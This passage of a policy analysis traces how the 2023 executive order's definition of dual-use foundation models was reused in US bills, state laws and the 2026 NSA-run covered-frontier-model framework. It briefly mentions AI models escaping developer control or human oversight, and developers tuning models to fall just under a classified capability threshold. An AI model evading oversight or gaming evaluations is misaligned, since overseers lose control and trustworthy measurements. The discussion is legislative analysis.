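Members of Congress began borrowing from section 3(k) less than two months after the order and were still using parts of it in 2026. Few bills used the name "dual-use foundation model". Most reused single clauses, especially the one about high performance at risky tasks, or took the 10^26 computing threshold from the order's reporting requirement. The bills from 2023 and 2024 lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Those from 2025 and 2026 will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first.

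### A near-copy for a different purpose

On 22 December 2023, Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (H.R. 6881). It would have required the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, to decide what developers must disclose about their models' training data and operation. The bill's definition of "foundation model" has all five elements of the order's section 3(k), in the same order and almost the same words, and keeps the safeguards sentence. It leaves out the three examples of danger and changes "pose" to "could pose" in the phrase about tasks that pose a serious risk.

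The biggest change in H.R. 6881 is to the parameter floor, which falls from tens of billions to one billion. Mistral 7B was too small for the order but would have met the bill's floor. However, the bill only requires that a model "generally contains" a billion parameters. The order applied "generally" to the training method, where it could mean "for most of the training". It is unclear what the word adds to a parameter count, which is a single number, or whether a model with 900 million parameters would qualify.

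The capability element didn't suit the bill's purpose. The findings in H.R. 6881 are about copyright and about biased or inaccurate answers on matters such as health, loans and housing. The lawsuits they mention include Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. But a model counted as a "foundation model" only if it performed well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. An image generator trained on copyrighted photographs might not meet that test. Read literally, the definition excluded many of the models that worried the sponsors. They probably took it from the order because it was the newest official definition available.

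To be covered, a company also needed more than 30,000 monthly users or a model that produced more than 100,000 outputs a month. These numbers are low. A chatbot with 30,000 users would exceed the output threshold if each user asked four questions a month. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's tracking page, *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023), shows no later action.

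### The 2026 version

On 26 March 2026, Beyer introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. The bill solves the earlier bill's main problem by removing danger from the definition of "foundation model". The definition keeps the criteria of broad data, self-supervision and a soft minimum of a billion parameters. It loosens the order's requirement of a wide range of contexts, so that a wide range of tasks or outputs also suffices, and requires that a model be "designed for generality of output".

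The capability element moves to the definition of the companies that the bill covers. A company that offers a foundation model is covered if the model meets any one of four tests:

- it shows "high levels of performance" at tasks that could pose a significant risk, or someone could easily modify it to do so;
- it has more than 10 million monthly users;
- people download it more than 10 million times a month, if a user typically downloads it once;
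- its training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the same company.

This makes the vague wording matter much less for enforcement. Under section 3(k), a company could avoid the definition by winning an argument about one element. Under H.R. 8094, the FTC could count a popular chatbot's users instead of having to prove that the chatbot is dangerous. The capability test would determine coverage only for companies below all three thresholds.

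For those companies, though, the test is far broader than the order's, mainly because it adds consumer protection and civil rights to the list of interests at risk. Changing "serious" to "significant" probably also broadens it a little. Ranking job applicants, for example, could pose a significant risk to civil rights, and nearly any capable language model can do it well. On a literal reading, the test covers almost every good language model with a billion parameters, even if few people use it.

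The additions follow from the bill's purpose. The sponsors' announcement from the Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Beyer, Lawler, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, describes biased models leading to rejected housing and loan applications and faulty medical decisions. It also promises to protect small deployers and researchers, which is hard to reconcile with a capability test that has no minimum number of users. Small and new businesses would get help with compliance and three months without penalties, but no exemption. Only a "fully open-source" model is exempt, a phrase the bill doesn't define, so a company that publishes its weights but not its training data couldn't be sure its model was exempt. The stakes are fairly low because the duties are about disclosure, and the FTC would have to tell a company that it was covered at least 14 days before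 taking enforcement action.

Moving the capability element also broke two other provisions of H.R. 8094. The safeguards sentence remained in the definition of "foundation model", where it has almost no effect, because refusal training doesn't change how many parameters a model has or what data it learned from. The capability test has no such sentence, so the developer of a closed model could argue that its product doesn't "exhibit" the ability because it refuses dangerous requests, an argument the order's drafters had ruled out.

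The other problem is wording left over from 2023 that lets the FTC update the number of "monthly output instances" in the first test, which no longer contains a number. The FTC could adjust the figures for users, downloads and computing power, but the updating provision doesn't let it define "high levels" of performance. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced.

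### Export-control bills

In export control, the capability element would have had more serious consequences. Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, and three colleagues from both parties introduced the *ENFORCE Act* (H.R. 8315) in May 2024. The bill would have let the government require a license to export a "covered artificial intelligence system". According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Bipartisan Coalition of House Lawmakers Introduces Legislation*, it would also have given the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control over Americans' activities involving such systems.

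The ENFORCE Act copies the part of section 3(k) on dangerous capabilities more closely than any of the other bills. It keeps the criterion of high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk, all three examples and the sentence on safeguards. It drops the rest of the definition, including the criteria of broad training data, self-supervision, a minimum number of parameters and applicability across a wide range of contexts. It also counts only risks to national security and foreign policy.

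Several changes of wording widen the category. The order's test was whether someone could "easily" modify a model, while the ENFORCE Act's is whether someone could "foreseeably" do so. A million-dollar project to retrain an open-weight model takes too much money and skill to be easy, but it is foreseeable, since OpenAI has run one on its own model to see what an attacker could do. The weapons example now covers "experts or non-experts", so it no longer matters whether a chemist counts as an expert in virology. The change leaves open the harder question of how much help an expert must get before a barrier has fallen "substantially".

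The ENFORCE Act also covers systems that one can "reasonably" expect to have these abilities, for instance because they are technically similar to models that unexpectedly developed them. This lets developers judge a model before testing it, which section 3(k) did not. If one model can break into company networks, its larger successor is almost certainly covered too.

This definition was interim, and the Commerce Department would have had a year to write its own in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments. Because Congress would have expressly assigned Commerce that task, a court would probably have deferred more to the result than to a definition that came only from the president. The bill's weakness was that it put the safeguards sentence into a licensing rule, so a company's safeguards would have counted in its favor only if Commerce chose to let them. The Foreign Affairs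 Committee approved the bill in May 2024, but the full House never voted on it.

The *Remote Access Security Act* (H.R. 8152), which also reused the order's examples, got further, passing the House on 9 September 2024. Export rules can stop a company from shipping advanced chips to a buyer abroad, but the buyer may be able to rent the same chips over the internet. The bill would have extended the rules to such rentals where they may pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, for example by letting a customer train a model that could do one of the three things on the order's list. The bill thus applied the examples to models that customers might build, whose abilities are even harder to judge in advance than those of existing models.

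The order's third example left unclear whether the model or the person using it would be evading human control or oversight. H.R. 8152 added the words "of automated systems" after "oversight", which makes it fairly clear that the danger is a machine escaping supervision. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and died there.

The House passed a new version, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives text of the bill drops the examples and has the Commerce Secretary determine whether the use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. This is clearer for companies, because they can wait for the Secretary's decision instead of interpreting a list, but it also leaves the Secretary much freer to decide what counts as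 a risk.

The Senate counterpart, S. 3519, comes closest to the order's own term. It refers to training "an artificial intelligence dual-use model" that substantially lowers the barrier to weapons for experts or non-experts. The bill omits the word "foundation", so the phrase doesn't suggest that the model has to be general-purpose. The Senate bill also sets a stricter test than the House one, because the Secretary must find that the use of an item "has demonstrated" a serious risk. That wording seems to require some evidence of the danger, not just a plausible forecast.

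The think tank IAPS writes in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text covers customers who rent raw computing power, but not those who train models on a managed platform. The House text also covers software that people use online, and IAPS thinks it could give BIS clear authority over foreign access to American AI models themselves, including chatbots.

### Foundation models without a danger test

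Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and three colleagues introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) on 26 February 2026. The bill defines a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale" that is adaptable to many downstream tasks. "Broad data" is the only element of the order's definition that the bill repeats word for word. "At scale", "adaptable" and "downstream tasks" appear in the Stanford definition from 2021 but not in section 3(k), so the drafters may not have drawn on the order at all.

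The definition in S. 3952 would cover BERT, the language model that Google used for search. That does no harm, because the bill would mainly give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a statutory basis and have it develop voluntary guidance. The definition would not require anyone to file a report. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee.

Two House texts from the summer of 2026 combine a similarly short definition with the computing threshold. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June. In July they and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). They had developed it as part of the same framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's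 office. Both texts define a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Such a model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations.

Both texts count the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This closes a gap in the rule BIS proposed in 2024, which applied the threshold to each training run separately.

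The FRONTIER Act keeps the order's concern with danger but uses it at a later stage. The computing threshold determines which models the bill covers, and developers then have to assess whether those models could pose a "catastrophic risk". This is the two-stage design that Heim and Koessler recommended. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also answers several questions that section 3(k) left open:

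- **How serious?** The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- **Compared with what?** Help with a weapon counts only if it isn't publicly available. Information that anyone can get elsewhere is excluded, but another foundation model doesn't count as "elsewhere". A company couldn't defend its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same advice.
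- **Who evades control?** The model does, by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The June draft's definition lacked the exclusion for information available elsewhere. "Foreseeable and material risk" is still vague about probability, but misjudging it would no longer determine whether a company is covered at all.

The FRONTIER Act also ties its duties to a company's size. A "large" developer, one with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in the previous three years, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A "very large" one, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, must also be assessed by a licensed outside organization. A spending threshold spares small firms much more directly than the order's parameter floor does.

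Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page still listed it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee that month. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

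State laws did adopt the computing threshold. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado's article for the Center for Data Innovation, compares three of them. California's SB 53 covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations and applies its strictest rules to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act at first also required a training cost of at least $100 million and covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same threshold. *A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests it was no coincidence that the federal draft in June came so soon after the Illinois legislature passed its bill.

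### What each omission changes

The table compares the definitions that decide which models or companies each text covers.

| | Order, section 3(k) | H.R. 6881 (2023) | ENFORCE Act (2024) | H.R. 8094 (2026) | S. 3952 (2026) | FRONTIER Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad data | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-supervision | "Generally" | "Generally" | No | "Generally" | No | No |
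| Minimum parameters | Tens of billions | "Generally" 1 billion | None | "Generally" 1 billion | None | None |
| Range of use | Many contexts | Many contexts | No | General output, plus many contexts, tasks or outputs | Adaptable to many tasks | General output, adaptable to many tasks |
| High performance at risky tasks | Required | Required | Required, or reasonably expected | One of four tests | No | No |
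| Possible modification | "Easily" | "Easily" | "Foreseeably" | "Easily" | No | No |
| Three examples | Yes | No | Yes, reworded | No | No | No |
| Safeguards sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with little effect | No | No |
| Over 10^26 operations | For reporting only | No | No | One of four tests | No | Required |
| Status | Revoked January 2025 | Died in committee | Approved by House committee, May 2024; no floor vote | Sent to House committee, March 2026 | Sent to Senate committee, February 2026 | In House committee, September 2026 |

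Dropping the self-supervision requirement has little downside, because today's language models all use self-supervision. It also stops a developer from arguing that heavy reinforcement learning has taken its model out of the category.

Dropping the requirement that a model apply across a wide range of contexts matters much more. The drug-discovery system that produced thousands of toxic molecules falls outside section 3(k) because it does only one job, but it could qualify under the ENFORCE Act, as could a DNA model with dangerous abilities. This closes the order's most important gap, but the act could also cover a narrow product that finds and exploits software flaws for a security firm's customers. The firm would then need a license to sell it abroad. The FRONTIER Act makes the opposite choice and would probably exclude a model like Evo 2, which can only output DNA. It also has no counterpart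 to the order's lower computing threshold for biological models.

Lowering or removing the parameter floor extends the definition to models such as Cisco's 8-billion-parameter model, if they meet the other requirements. In the FRONTIER Act, the change makes no practical difference because the computing threshold already excludes small models. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the threshold.

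The FRONTIER Act omits the modification clause, so a developer doesn't have to predict how others might modify its model to know whether the law applies. The Act addresses modification later, by treating the release of a model's weights as a possible reason for a new risk assessment. It doesn't need the safeguards sentence either, because safeguards can't lower the amount of computing that went into a model. Assessors do consider safeguards when judging whether the risk is acceptable, so a developer can get credit for them, which section 3(k) did not allow.

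The most consequential omission is the capability element. The computing threshold is much easier to apply, but a model that breaks into company networks is outside the FRONTIER Act if its training took 9 × 10^25 operations. Maldonado points out that developers can also distill a large model into a small one that keeps much of its ability. New York's law covered that case before the amendments.

The threshold will also cover a growing number of models. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. He wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on capabilities and keep it current. The FRONTIER Act instead has a Commerce official review the threshold at least every two years, with the power to raise it but not lower it. The official could therefore keep the law from covering too many harmless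 models, but could not extend it to a dangerous model below the threshold.

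## The 2026 order on covered frontier models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, just over 16 months after revoking the 2023 order. Like section 3(k), it is meant to pick out the few AI models that the government most needs to know about. It calls them "covered frontier models" but doesn't define the term. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models qualify.

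### What the order set up

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model counts as covered. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, after consulting other officials.

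By the same deadline, 1 August, agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also choose together which "trusted partners" get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may wait longer. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

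The 2026 order imposes no duties on companies, so it didn't need to rely on a statute like the Defense Production Act. It also states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing of new models. Like the 2023 order, it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

### The two categories compared

| | 2023 order, section 3(k) | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Broad | No test |
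| Training method | "Generally" self-supervision | No test |
| Parameters | At least tens of billions | No test |
| Range of use | Many contexts | No test |
| Danger | High performance at tasks that pose a serious risk, with three examples | Cyber capability above a classified threshold |
| Later modification | Counts if it is easy | Not mentioned |
| Safeguards | Don't take a model out of the category | Not mentioned |
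| Who decides | Not stated | Director of the NSA |
| Consequence for the developer | Mandatory reports, above a computing threshold | Voluntary access for the government |

The 2026 order omits the first four elements of the section 3(k) definition, so coverage no longer depends on the meaning of "broad", "generally" or "tens of billions". A model with 8 billion parameters is covered if it is good enough at hacking. A program that only finds and exploits software flaws can also be covered, although section 3(k) excluded it because it does only one job.

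The bigger change is that the 2026 order keeps only hacking from the 2023 order's open-ended list of dangers. In a one-page summary, the House Republican Policy Committee explains that advanced models can find unknown flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human input. Weapons and deception are also real risks, but the 2026 order doesn't count them. A model that helps novices plan a radiological attack, as an unreleased Amazon model did in a trial on paper, isn't covered unless it is also good at hacking.

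The narrower test may miss few general-purpose models, since the best ones tend to be good at both hacking and biology. But it would miss specialized biological models, such as a successor to Evo 2 that could be very dangerous and still score zero on a hacking test.

Unlike the 2023 order, the 2026 order doesn't address safeguards or modification. The NSA will probably switch off a model's safeguards before testing it, as other government testers do, but the order doesn't require this.

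The new category is better than section 3(k) in one way, because a developer can ask whether its model qualifies and get an answer. But the model has to exist before it can be tested, so the answer comes after the developer has paid for most of the training. Under the rule that BIS proposed in 2024, a company would have known before training began whether the rule covered it.

Because the scheme is voluntary, there is little to enforce. The NSA can test a closed model only if the developer provides access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

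### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June, well before the tests were due, Commerce used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff (Fortune, 2026). In response, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, probably because it had no reliable way to tell which users were American. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises other developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

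Commerce withdrew the controls 18 days later. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter of 30 June, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that a license was "no longer required". Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and began restoring access on 1 July.

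The government didn't need a published definition to act quickly on a dangerous capability. Congress never passed the ENFORCE Act's licensing rule for dangerous AI systems, but Commerce imposed a license requirement anyway. A directive that names two models is also clear to the company that receives it.

It is much less useful to other developers, who learned that Commerce had objected to Fable 5 on national security grounds but not what level of ability had prompted the objection. Gizmodo describes Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, as having additional guardrails, so a developer could reasonably guess that guardrails wouldn't prevent an objection to its own model either.

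Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The wider release followed on 9 July. Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, and that the program is voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank from the opposite side of politics, had published much the same view in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

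Conner can't show that OpenAI acted out of fear. The company described the request as part of its ongoing work with the government, and it may have wanted a cautious release anyway. But despite the order's promises about licensing, it is hard to refuse a request from officials who have just taken a rival's best models off the market.

Conner also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. A published definition might not have prevented it, but would have let Anthropic judge the risk of a ban before releasing Fable 5 and given both sides a standard for lifting the ban. Instead, Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the ban lifted, and another company in the same position couldn't be sure that the same commitments would be enough. Under the 2023 order, Anthropic would have had to report on such a model but could have released it.

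### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official said the voluntary framework had been finished on time but gave no details (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went through it with a group of companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among them. Nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph the document.

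The public knows the framework's contents only through people briefed on it. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, a company would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

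If that account is right, the framework revives some of the problems with section 3(k). "National security risks" sounds broader than the hacking ability the order tells the NSA to measure, and what counts as "state-of-the-art" changes over time. One person familiar with the talks told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling industry "you know what I mean" (*Scoop*, 9 September 2026).

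The 2026 order excludes open models, reversing the priorities of the 2023 order, which had a whole provision on them. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, so a skill that triggers a review in a closed model could soon appear in an open one without review. Officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. That might bring in American open models, but it would do little about Chinese ones, whose developers have no reason to volunteer. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

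Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A first batch of 132 pages arrived in mid-September, but it revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

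On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the index of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could get early access to a covered model.

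The oldest of those messages is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials may have applied the label "covered" only later, when they wrote the index. If not, they were treating at least one model as covered before they had finished the rules. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November.

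### Whether the criteria should be secret

The Office of the National Cyber Director, which wrote the October letter, is the main defender of secrecy. It claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The letter as summarized includes no explanation, but there are fairly obvious reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A realistic hacking test contains working attacks, or at least good hints about where to look for them. Publishing it would also show foreign governments which abilities the NSA worries about, and developers could train a model to do well on it or to fall just short of the threshold.

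Another argument for the 2026 approach is that the NSA can change its threshold as soon as models improve, without amending a regulation. This is an advantage of leaving the threshold out of the order, and it doesn't require classifying the threshold, since an agency could publish a new one every month.

The critics are a mixed group. The Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, which agree on little else, both signed *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The signers argue that sharing a framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and could entrench the biggest labs' models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Juan Londoño of the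 Cato Institute told PBS that the order was a step in the right direction, but worried about how vaguely the government would choose models for scrutiny.

A company can't check the NSA's assessment of its model. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn its score, but it has no right to see how the NSA arrived at it. According to The Next Web, companies also can't publicly evaluate or challenge the thresholds. A company that thought the NSA had made a mistake, such as counting an attack that worked only because of a setup error, might never learn enough to prove it.

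Courts also have almost nothing to review while the scheme stays voluntary. That would change if Commerce restricted a model based on a classified score, as it now plausibly could. Judges can read classified evidence in private, but they would hear only one side of a very technical question, and they usually defer to the executive on national security. Conner wants Congress to guarantee disclosure and judicial review whenever the government restricts a model.

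The coalition accepts in its letter that the government may have good reasons to withhold some parts of the framework. It asks for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details, which is much less than asking for the tests to be published. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes models' results on its hardest practice network but not the network itself. The NSA could likewise keep its targets secret but publish the kind of attack a model has to complete, the tools and number of attempts allowed, and whether the model's safeguards are on or off. A developer could then make a decent guess about whether its model is covered before asking.
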